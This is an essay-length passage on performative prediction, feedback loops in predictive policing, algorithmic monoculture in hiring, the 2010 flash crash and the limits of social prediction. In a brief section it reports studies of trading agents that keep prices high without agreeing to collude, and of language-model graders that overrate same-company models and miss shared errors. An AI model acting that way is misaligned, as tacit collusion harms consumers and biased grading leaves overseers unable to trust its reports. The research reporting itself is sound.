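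Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed a related problem at about the same time. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Suppose people with many open credit lines default on loans more often, and lenders begin to mark such applicants down. Some applicants will close credit lines before they apply, especially if many lenders use the same score. Closing them does not make these applicants better able to repay, so the number of open credit lines becomes a poorer guide to who will default. Veale's *Shadow of the smart machine* cites guides to improving credit scores as a sign of such behaviour.

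Some responses to a measure leave it accurate. An applicant who raises a credit score by paying every bill on time for two years has probably become a better risk. How much accuracy a measure loses when people respond to it therefore depends on whether faking a good result is easier than improving what it measures.

### Performative prediction

Philosophers call an utterance performative when saying it does something in the world, as a promise does. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) applied the word to machine learning. The usual theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source that the model does not affect. The paper replaces this source with a distribution map. If θ stands for the numbers that define a model, the map assigns to each θ a distribution D(θ), the pattern of cases and outcomes that arises once people act on that model's predictions.

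The quality of a model then depends on θ twice. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, or penalty, for the model's error on a case z, the average loss after deployment is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is optimal if it minimizes PR(θ). It is stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its deployment produces. Retraining a stable model on fresh data returns the same model.

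A prediction can match how people behave in response to it and still have a higher average error than another prediction. Perdomo and colleagues showed this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic fits a video site. Suppose the site displays a video more prominently when it predicts more clicks. The true chance of a click is 70%, plus one-fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 75% is stable, because it raises the true chance to 75%. A prediction of about 83% is too high, since only about 77% of visitors then click, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188. The higher prediction leads more visitors to click, and people are easier to predict when more of them make the same choice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error "steering", as opposed to "learning".

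Most organisations do neither calculation. They retrain the model on recent data, deploy it, and repeat. Whether this settles down can be seen in a simple case. Suppose a traffic service forecasts the delay on a bridge, and that the actual delay averages 30 minutes minus half the forecast, because some drivers who hear of a long delay go another way. The service uses squared loss, for which the best forecast is the average of the observed delays. Each new forecast is therefore

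f(t + 1) = 30 − 0.5 f(t).

If the service starts with a forecast of 0, its next forecasts are 30, 15, 22.5 and 18.75. The distance from 20 halves in each round, so the forecasts settle at 20. That forecast is correct, since 30 minus half of 20 is 20.

Now suppose that drivers react more strongly, so that the delay averages 30 minutes minus 1.2 times the forecast. A forecast of about 13.6 minutes would come true. But a service that starts at 14 will move to 13.2, then 14.16, then 13.01, with each swing 20% wider than the last. A real delay cannot fall below zero, so the forecasts end up alternating between 0 and 30. Drivers fill the bridge when the service forecasts no delay and avoid it when the service forecasts a long one, so every forecast would be wrong even if the operators retrained for years on perfect data.

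Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition that separates the two cases. The first ingredient is the sensitivity ε, which limits how far the data can move when the model changes:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

Here W is the earth mover's distance, roughly the work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The second is the curvature of the loss, γ, which measures how steeply the penalty rises as a model moves away from the best one. The third, β, measures the smoothness of the loss: it caps how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes, and a smaller β means a smoother loss. Retraining is certain to converge to a single stable model if

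ε < γ/β.

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For squared loss, γ and β both equal 2, so the sensitivity must be below 1. The first group of drivers had a sensitivity of 0.5 and the second 1.2.

The condition guarantees that retraining settles, though some systems that violate it also settle. It cannot be relaxed in general, because Perdomo and colleagues constructed examples, one for each of their assumptions, in which the assumption fails and retraining never settles. They also showed that with a suitable loss and low sensitivity, every stable model is close to an optimal one. These results are somewhat reassuring where people respond weakly to predictions, but much less so where they respond strongly.

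### Patrols and crime records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. This can create a feedback loop even if nobody commits more or fewer crimes, because officers mostly record the crimes they find where they are sent.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated drug use without police data by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but in 2010 police recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a large supplier of predictive policing software. It would have directed police towards Black residents at roughly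 twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same for both groups.

They then simulated this feedback loop for each day of 2011, assuming that officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and feeding those extra crimes back into the records. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere, and they described the software as "predicting future policing, not future crime".

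The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, notes that this study did not use predictions PredPol had made for a real police force. Others objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison, and that any records that cover some neighbourhoods better than others would cause the same problem. Her answer defends the mechanism, but the 20% was an assumption, so the simulation cannot show how strong the loop is in practice.

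*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a version of the Pólya urn. An officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, and decides where to go each morning by drawing a ball from an urn that holds a different colour for each. Finding a crime there adds another ball of that colour to the urn. When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start. When the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the patrols end up going entirely to B. B's slightly higher crime rate adds slightly more balls, which lead to more patrols, which find more crime.

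The urn behaved the same way with estimates for Oakland. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls. Patrols assigned in proportion to estimated drug use would have gone to the first area 56.7% of the time, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn moved towards sending every patrol there. When Ensign and colleagues gave equal weight to crimes that residents reported, the error shrank but did not disappear.

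Their proposed correction is to discard some of the incidents officers find. If officers go to A 90% of the time, they should drop 90% of the incidents they find there and 10% of those they find in B. With equal crime rates, each neighbourhood then adds incidents to the data at the same pace, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In simulations, the corrected urn reached the true ratio, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around it. The correction requires access only to the software's input data, not to its internal workings.

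Reweighting patrols requires officers to find crime, and residents to report it, at rates that match the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledged that it might fail otherwise. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom go to the police. Reweighting patrols cannot add unreported crimes to the data.

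Semsar and colleagues simulated policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with high recorded crime. They found feedback in both. Over 300 simulated days, the predictive software was fairer and more accurate, but its bias grew faster. In some runs, the patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods. The form of such a feedback loop can therefore be predictable even though its direction depends on the city and its records.

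### Evidence from outside simulations

The best field evidence on policing comes from a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013, analysed in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Each day, officers received a map with twenty small target areas. Days were randomly assigned to use areas chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers did not know which. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests were about twice as high in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but so was crime.

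This result is evidence against the algorithm having made arrests more biased immediately, but it provides little evidence about a feedback loop that builds slowly. The algorithm's days and the analysts' days took place in the same divisions and added to the same crime records, so a gradual distortion would have affected both. The algorithm also used reports of burglary and car theft, which depend less on where officers are than drug arrests do. Brantingham and colleagues accepted that the trial could not show whether arrests under either method were fair, because it compared the algorithm with human analysts.

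Online advertising provides a cleaner measurement of how much acting on a prediction can change the outcome. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier observational study of search advertisements, which found that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised clicks from about 2.3 to 2.8 per hundred displays, an increase of 21%. A search engine that gives the first slot to the advertisement it predicts will get the most clicks will therefore cause some of those clicks.

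Most of the work published in 2026 is mathematical or relies on simulations, and field trials are scarce. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention testing to detect whether an outcome depends on the prediction itself as well as on the facts of the case. An ordinary accuracy check cannot reveal this, because a self-fulfilling model passes it. Somebody has to vary the prediction, or what people do with it, across comparable cases. Hospitals and courts will understandably be slower to do that than a website placing advertisements.

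### Imposing order

In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent criminal record, and warned him not to commit further crimes. Lum and Isaac report that McDaniel was one of about 400 people on a "heat list" that the police had compiled from arrest data and locations. Officers who read the list took a statistical pattern to be a fact about him.

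In *The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane (2021) argues that people are complex adaptive systems, and hence ambiguous and inherently unpredictable. She objects that machine learning sorts them into fixed categories. The patterns it finds are often old norms and stereotypes, and acting on them imposes order and stability on people who would otherwise keep changing. In her view, the predictions are both mistaken and harmful, above all to people at the margins of society.

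The evidence on feedback cannot support a claim as strong as "inherently unpredictable." Drivers respond to traffic forecasts, but the delay on the bridge could still settle at a predictable 20 minutes. Birhane's two complaints also seem to be in tension, because a system that forced people into its categories would become more accurate. Merton's example of the strikebreakers resolves this tension. The unionists' belief matched the records, but they were wrong about why the records looked that way and about what would happen if the unions admitted the workers they had excluded. This supports Birhane's strongest point, that a good fit to the data is no evidence that the people in them could not have lived differently.

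The same point applies to stability. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. In the urn with crime rates of 10% and 11%, sending every patrol to B is stable, and no crime that officers find will ever count against it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects more broadly to treating equilibrium as the goal. It argues that performativity is a basic condition of all applied machine learning, not a technical problem to be solved, so institutions should stay continuously involved. The paper also describes a famous case from finance. Traders used the Black–Scholes–Merton formula (this Merton was the sociologist's son) to price options, and their trades brought prices closer to it, so its predictions improved because people had adopted it.

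### Allowing for the response

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern's argument by showing that a public forecast can come true even after everyone has reacted to it. Let R(y) be the outcome when the forecast is y, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. At a forecast of 0 the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and at 1 it cannot be higher. If R is continuous (has no jumps), the outcome must therefore equal the forecast for some forecast from 0 to 1. A forecaster who knows R can find that forecast and publish it. On the bridge with the milder drivers, the service could announce 20 minutes on the first day and be right.

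The forecaster may not need to know R in advance. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that when an outcome is a fixed part plus some multiple of the prediction, two rounds of retraining are enough to work out both. In the example where drivers' reactions moved the forecast from 14 to 13.2 to 14.16, the second change, +0.96, is −1.2 times the first, −0.8, so R is −1.2. The fixed part is 13.2 + 1.2 × 14 = 30, and the resting point is 30/2.2, or about 13.6. The service can go straight to that forecast, which ordinary retraining would never have reached. Strong reactions alone therefore do not make prediction impossible, although real delays are noisy and the service would need many days of data for each round.

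If people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at some point, there may be no forecast that comes true. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 1 whenever the forecast is below one-half and 0 otherwise. Social responses can be nearly this abrupt. In Granovetter's crowd, a tiny change in the spread of thresholds took the number of rioters from about six to nearly 100. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when responses are strong, a single stable model may not exist or may be impractical to compute. It proves that methods which keep updating can still achieve a form of stability, whatever way people respond. This helps whoever runs the model, but it does not predict where society will end up.

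More than one forecast can also be correct once published. If a trusted authority announces that Merton's bank will survive, depositors leave their money in and it survives. If the authority announces that the bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and it fails. Even a forecaster who knows exactly how depositors will respond cannot use accuracy to decide between the two forecasts, so choosing a forecast means choosing an outcome. This power has limits, since the very best songs in Music Lab recovered from a false ranking, but a bank has no comparable quality that would bring depositors back after it has closed.

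How people respond may also change. The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. But drivers who discover that the traffic service allows for their reactions may react differently next time. Hardt shows that if the fixed part and the response strength both drift, successive forecasts are no longer enough to determine either one without further assumptions. The traffic service can at least re-estimate every week from thousands of bridge crossings, while the makers of a new technology have no earlier rounds to learn from before its first release.

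## What machine learning adds

Machine learning has no direct precedent to learn from, but neither did the telephone or the car when they were introduced. Its social effects would be harder to predict than theirs only if it strengthened the mechanisms that limit prediction or added new ones. It might do so because thousands of organisations can rely on the same model, because automated systems can react to one another faster than people can intervene, or because the software itself can adapt.

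### One model with many users

When farmers all plant the same variety of wheat, one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, compared this to algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm and a fault in it affects them all. They found that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong and it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces.

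A simplified version of their model has two firms and three applicants, one strong and two equally weak. Each firm hires one person. One firm, picked at random, chooses first, and the other chooses from the two remaining applicants. A firm can rely on its own recruiters, who rank the strong applicant first 50% of the time, or on a screening tool that does so 60% of the time. When either ranks a weak applicant first, the strong applicant is equally likely to come second or third. Each firm's recruiters rank the applicants independently of the other's, but the tool gives both firms the same ranking.

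If both firms use recruiters, the firm that chooses first hires the strong applicant half the time. When it fails, the other firm's recruiters prefer the strong applicant to the remaining weak one 62.5% of the time. One of the firms therefore hires the strong applicant in 81.25% of cases. If both firms use the tool, the firm that chooses first hires the strong applicant 60% of the time. When it fails, the other firm takes the next applicant on the same list, who is the strong one only half the time, so one of the firms hires the strong applicant in 80% of cases. Although the tool is more accurate than the recruiters, the firms do slightly worse when both use it because the second firm doesn't make an independent judgment.

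When both firms use the tool, each firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant falls from 40.6% to 40%. Neither can gain by going back to its recruiters while the other keeps the tool, because its chance would then drop to 37.5%. If both still used recruiters, a firm that switched to the tool would raise its chance to 47.5%. Each firm therefore has good reason to buy the tool whatever the other does, even though both are worse off when both use it.

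This happens only when the tool's accuracy falls within a narrow range. Both firms would benefit from a tool that ranked the strong applicant first more than 62.5% of the time. If the tool did so less than about 56% of the time, a firm whose rival had bought it would do better to keep its recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a range exists however good the recruiters are, if the ranking errors meet two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the applicant ranked first on either list must still be better on average than the one ranked second. A firm that chooses second must also do better when the rival that chose first was less accurate. One standard model of ranking errors, the Mallows model, always meets both conditions. Under another, the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a list makes no difference.

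The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated were mostly small. In one case with three candidates, the firms did about 4% worse, and in a case with three firms, each obtained a value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that firms that choose their own sources of advice obtain at least half of the total value that the best arrangement would give them. This holds if no hire has negative value and every ranking is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than in the wrong one. The researchers describe this as reassuring, but half is a lot to lose, and the guarantee weakens when the rankings are systematically biased.

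### Who gets rejected everywhere

Critics of algorithmic monoculture worry more about applicants than about firms, because a person rejected by an algorithm at one employer may face the same algorithm at every other. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the number of people without work depends on the number of jobs. If every firm uses the same ranking, the runner-up at one firm gets the job at the next. Different algorithms can also exclude the same person repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, leaving B without work. If both rankings reverse the following year, the firms hire the same two people and B is left out again.

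This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment, but it doesn't settle who ends up unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan (Raghavan also helped start the debate) accept that several independent algorithms can together make better choices than a single algorithm that is as accurate as each of them. They suggest combining the algorithms into a single scoring system, but doubt whether this is practical.

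Firms that use different products may not get independent assessments. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate new text. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and unrelated.

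Some of that agreement is reasonable, because a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate agreement based on qualifications from agreement based on prejudice. They tested ten models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training made the models better at matching applicants to jobs, but it also raised the share of applicants rejected by all ten from 5.6% to 17.3%. That share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because eight of the ten models had become less favourable to older people. Earlier research on American employers had found that discrimination varied greatly between firms, so an applicant who faced it at one firm might be treated better at another.

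The best evidence from real hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on how they played online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, which is more than chance would produce. To bring that share below 0.1%, applicants would have needed to apply for 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The paper also re-examines an experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large American companies, where the rejections fitted independent decisions very closely. The pymetrics records end in 2022 and cover only one vendor, but they suggest that shared software changes the pattern of rejections.

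Monoculture has mixed effects on prediction. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to detect when every outcome depends on one ranking than when it depends on many algorithms and the order in which firms hire. But shared errors undermine the averaging that lets a life insurer predict deaths. If n firms make errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two firms' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

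σ² [1/n + (1 − 1/n) ρ].

If firms' errors are independent, the average error of 100 firms has one-hundredth of the variance of a single firm's error. With a correlation of 0.25 between any two firms' errors, the average of all 100 varies about as much as the average of four independent firms. Adding more firms hardly reduces that variance, so a forecaster can't assume that mistakes will cancel out.

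Shared judgement is also older than machine learning. Lenders relied on common credit scores, and universities on common entrance tests, long before language models existed. A model can extend shared judgement across different kinds of decisions, since the same one can screen job applicants, assess loans and moderate online discussions.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of the shares of large American companies, fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and regained most of the loss before the market closed. A joint report by US regulators that September focused on an investment firm's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

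High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and then sold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the program responded by selling faster. In one 14-second period, these traders accounted for about half of all trading in the contracts, exchanging more than 27,000 but adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then halted trading for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and soon began to recover.

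A rough calculation shows how trading volume could keep increasing. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k more times within the next minute. Every contract traded in one minute then leads to 0.09(1 + k) trades in the next. If k exceeds about ten, that number is above one, and the program's own sales are enough to keep volume rising. The seller's rule was harmless in a market where buyers held on to what they bought, so testing it there would have revealed no problem.

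People still disagree about what caused the crash. The exchange disputed the emphasis on a single seller, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. The five-second halt worked even though nobody knew the cause. Its designers needed only a pattern prediction, that prices would sometimes fall too fast for buyers to respond.

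The crash is evidence more about automation than about learning, because programs with fixed rules can produce it. Speed gives people less time to notice and interrupt a feedback loop, though it does not make the loop harder to understand. Speed matters less in areas where decisions take months anyway, such as university admissions.

### Software that adapts

The 2010 selling program would have followed its 9% rule until somebody changed it. Many machine-learning systems change as their operators retrain them on new data, which can create feedback. AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps and choose each step based on the last, can also adjust their behaviour while they work. When these agents interact, each can adapt to what the others do.

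*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer research organisation in Germany, examines what could go wrong in an electricity network where software agents trade power. The agents might all buy or sell together and make prices swing. They might also keep prices high without agreeing to collude or being programmed to, because an agent has no reason to cut its price if it finds that its rivals match every cut. The study is based on constructed scenarios and a review of earlier work, so it can show which problems to look for but not how often they will happen.

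Studies of how AI systems affect one another are narrower. Kim and colleagues tested the common practice of using one language model to grade another. The grading models overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it too. They overrated models from the same company even more. A developer who uses one model to supervise another may therefore miss the mistakes that both make. Bone and colleagues also cite an experiment with markets for predicting prices, in which language models behaved more uniformly than people did.

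Markets already have adaptive participants, since human traders adapt. Software agents could make outcomes harder to predict if they adapt much faster than people, or if so many are copies of the same model that they all change in the same direction. A developer who tests one agent at a time could miss both problems, because neither is a property of a single agent.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) makes a similar criticism of European law. In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, and decades of research have traced it to the connections between institutions. The European Union's AI Act instead ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By that measure, a small model built into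 critical infrastructure could escape attention, while a much larger one with few users would not. The paper proposes also examining failures that several models share, and what happens when a model becomes part of an online platform or a public institution.

### The exam grades of 2020

The clearest example comes from England's exam regulator, Ofqual. When the Covid-19 pandemic forced the cancellation of A-level exams, on which most university places in England depend, Ofqual used an algorithm to award grades instead. Teachers ranked their pupils, and the algorithm assigned grades based largely on how each school's pupils had done in earlier years. Complexity Science Hub's *Experts Urge Complex Systems Approach to Assess AI Risks* reports that 40% of students received lower marks than they could reasonably have expected, and that pupils from disadvantaged communities suffered most. The government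 abandoned the grades within days.

If two schools each average two top grades a year, an algorithm that follows past results gives two to each, even in a year when four pupils at one school deserve a top grade and none at the other do. The total is right, and over many years each school's average would be right too, so a check for grade inflation would not detect the error. But two pupils lose grades they deserved. If their university offers required a top grade, they lose their places as well, while a pupil whose offer required less would keep the place despite the same error.

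These errors also follow a pattern. An outstanding pupil at a school with weak past results is likely to get too low a grade, and a struggling pupil at a successful school is likely to get too high a one. *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* (Kondor, Hafez and colleagues, 2024) points out that the errors may be biased even if the typical grades are not. Because grades affect the rest of a pupil's life, biased errors could widen existing inequalities, and the results could reinforce stereotypes about the pupils who did badly.

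A test on past exam results could have shown how often the algorithm would be wrong, and for whom, but not how much harm a wrong grade would do, because that depended on universities, employers and the pupils themselves. The test also could not have settled what the grades were for. *Precision justice* observes that the government designed the algorithm around its own view of exams, as a way to keep the education system running, rather than around the individual's view. According to the Complexity Science Hub, the designers worried about grade inflation, while teachers who responded to the official consultation worried about the lasting effects of undeserved low grades.

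The teachers' responses make the case a weaker example of unpredictability, because people who knew the schools foresaw the harm, at least in outline, before the results came out. The failure is a reason to test a model together with the institution that will use it, and to listen to the people it will affect. Kondor and colleagues recommend small groups of experts and laypeople, along with computer simulations of long-term effects.

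One of their simulations follows a network of 2,000 people, 30% of them from a minority. An algorithm ranks people by their connections, and those with a high rank attract more connections. Over 60 rounds, the minority's share of the top tenth fell from 23.4% to 21.8%. Karimi, a co-author, warns that long-term risks can grow exponentially, but the decline in this simulation is gradual, and officials could measure this kind of change as it happens.

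### Two different claims about complexity

Ofqual's algorithm was a fairly simple statistical procedure. The complexity was in the schools, universities and families around it. People who apply complex-systems ideas to AI often claim instead that the software itself is a complex adaptive system.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2023 that deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI, are complex adaptive systems like ecosystems, markets and cultures. Their parts change together during training, and they develop abilities that nobody designed. He concluded that the usual engineering methods, such as building from separate modules and adding backups, are not enough to control them. Complex systems can also develop goals that their designers never gave them, as organisations often come to work for their own survival. Steinhardt recommended using a variety of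 AI systems to check one another, training models to have limited aims, and not building some systems at all.

He also considered the objection that an artificial neuron, unlike a trader or an animal, is not an agent. He replied that groups of neurons might act like agents, and that a network in use becomes part of a larger system of users and other software. The first reply is a conjecture about the inside of the network, while the second is much easier to accept but is about society.

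In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside described neural networks, the organisations that run them and the AI research community as complex systems, and argued that studying the parts separately was not enough to understand any of them. They wanted researchers to pursue several approaches to safety at once and to pay attention to organisational culture, because accidents in such systems usually have many contributing causes. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* likewise describes nonlinear growth, emergence and cascading failures in both AI systems and their surroundings.

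The argument that machine learning's social effects are hard to predict depends only on the claim that society is a complex adaptive system. Evidence that neural networks are hard to understand or control is not, by itself, evidence that their social effects are hard to predict. A strong chess program's next move is hard to predict, but anyone can predict that the program will beat an amateur. Conversely, engineers could describe the selling rule of 2010 in one sentence and still not foresee its effect on the market. The two difficulties combine when software acts with little supervision, because a forecaster has to anticipate both what the software will do and how people will respond.

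In *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020), Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, most of them at Google and DeepMind, cited Buckley and treated the social context of a machine-learning product as a complex adaptive system and the product as an intervention in it. They argued that fairness research looked too narrowly at a model's inputs and outputs, and that a study of software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release, for instance, should include how judges, defendants and families make decisions. They proposed that developers and the people affected draw diagrams of causes and effects together, including feedback loops and delays.

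Such a diagram might have helped Ofqual by connecting a lowered grade to a lost university place. It would not have produced a forecast on its own, since its arrows don't show how strong each effect is. Martin and colleagues accept that everyone's theory of causes is incomplete. Drawing the diagram in a group can fill gaps only if a member knows what is missing.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, compare language models with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which are older systematic ways of reorganising relations between people. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, and an official form reduces a person's life to a few categories. Similarly, a language model lets its users draw on the writing of millions of strangers. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an earlier article that their essay builds on, makes the same comparison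 with print and internet search.

On this view, machine learning is another case of an old problem. Farrell and Shalizi call its consequences "impossible to predict", but they say much the same of the Industrial Revolution, and they think social scientists can map the effects as they happen. They compare models to libraries. That comparison fits a model that answers questions better than it fits an agent that trades or sends messages on its own. They also reject the idea that models are becoming self-motivated agents, but an agent can set off a chain of reactions without having motives, as the seller's program did in 2010.

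Machine learning is in one respect easier to study than a market or a bureaucracy, because researchers with access to a model can rerun it on any case they like. Bommasani and colleagues scored every applicant for every position in the pymetrics records and found that each would have received at least one recommendation, although many had received none for the jobs they applied for. No study of human recruiters could have done this for three million people. The method can show what the software would have recommended, but not how applicants would have reacted had they known how it worked. They might have played the games differently or applied elsewhere.

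## How much of social life has proved predictable

Thresholds, early luck and people's reactions to forecasts are all reasons to expect predictions about society to fail. To measure how often they fail and by how much, researchers have run contests in which teams use detailed records about people or online posts to predict hidden outcomes. Scores for single people and single posts have mostly been modest. Forecasts of totals and averages, which matter more for judging a technology, have a more mixed record.

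### Luck and ignorance

*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why success in social life may be hard to predict. Forecasters may lack data or a good enough model, which more work could fix, just as better instruments can improve predictions of a comet's return. Or success may depend partly on luck, like the roll of a die, so that even a perfect forecaster would know only the odds.

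Let S be the success of something, such as the sales of a novel, and let Q be its quality. Quality here has a very broad sense and covers everything stable about the novel and its market that affects how well it sells. The share of the variation in sales that remains when the forecaster knows Q is

F = E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S) = 1 − R².

The denominator measures how widely sales vary across all novels, and the numerator measures the average variation among novels of the same quality. If equal quality always led to equal sales, F would be 0 and R², the share of variance explained, would be 1. If quality made no difference, R² would be 0. Nobody knows Q perfectly, so this R² is an upper limit for real models.

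Suppose that half of all novels are good and sell 1,500 copies on average, and half are poor and sell 500. Within each group, sales have a standard deviation of 1,000 copies, which is a variance of 1,000,000. The difference between the groups adds 250,000. F, the within-group share of the variance, is then 1,000,000/1,250,000, or 0.8, and the ceiling on R² is 0.2. A publisher who could always tell good novels from poor ones could explain only a fifth of the variance in sales, even though good novels sell three times as many copies on average.

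This ceiling applies to ex-ante prediction, which uses only what is known before the process starts. A film studio can forecast a film's total takings much better after the opening weekend. Similarly, the winner in Arthur's market becomes predictable once one technology is far enough ahead. Martin and colleagues call this use of early results "peeking". It can help a studio adjust its advertising, but it comes too late to help decide whether to make the film.

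### Retweets

Martin and colleagues tested their idea on Twitter, where data were unusually plentiful. They took 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites, and tried to predict how many retweets each would get. Fewer than 3% got ten or more. They trained their models on the first three weeks of the month and used them to make predictions for the last week.

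The content of a tweet barely helped predict how widely it spread. R² stayed below 0.05 even when the models included how earlier tweets with the same link had done. Adding basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised R² to nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets the user's past tweets had received raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with complete information. That average alone predicted almost as well as all the other information combined, which Martin and colleagues took as a sign that much of the remaining variation was luck. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because something Twitter did not record might have explained more.

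They therefore simulated posts spreading like a disease through a network of seven million users. The forecaster knows who posted first and exactly how contagious the post is, but not how chance will affect its spread. The researchers ran 8 billion cascades, including 1,000 from each starting point, to measure how much the results varied from identical beginnings. When all posts were equally contagious, and about as contagious as those on Twitter, the highest R² the forecaster could reach was 0.93, and all of the predictable variation came from who had posted first. When contagiousness varied by just 15% from post to post, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, probably because the more contagious posts produced larger cascades whose sizes also varied more.

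Small gaps in knowledge lowered the ceiling further. In one set of simulations, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in estimating contagiousness rose from 20% to 30%. These figures come from a simple epidemic model, and R² gives heavy weight to a few enormous cascades, so other models and measures would give different ceilings. Still, the drop suggests that a forecaster who knows nearly everything about a post may do much worse than one who knows everything.

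### Life outcomes

People's lives might be easier to predict from their circumstances than retweets are from theirs. Matthew Salganik, who had run the Music Lab experiment, helped to organise a test of this called the Fragile Families Challenge. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The data came from a long-running study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Many of the parents were unmarried. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and the children, tested the children and visited their homes.

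The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's grades, the child's grit, material hardship, eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. They were given the outcomes for half the families to learn from and had to predict the rest. A real forecaster would have had a harder task, with no outcomes to learn from.

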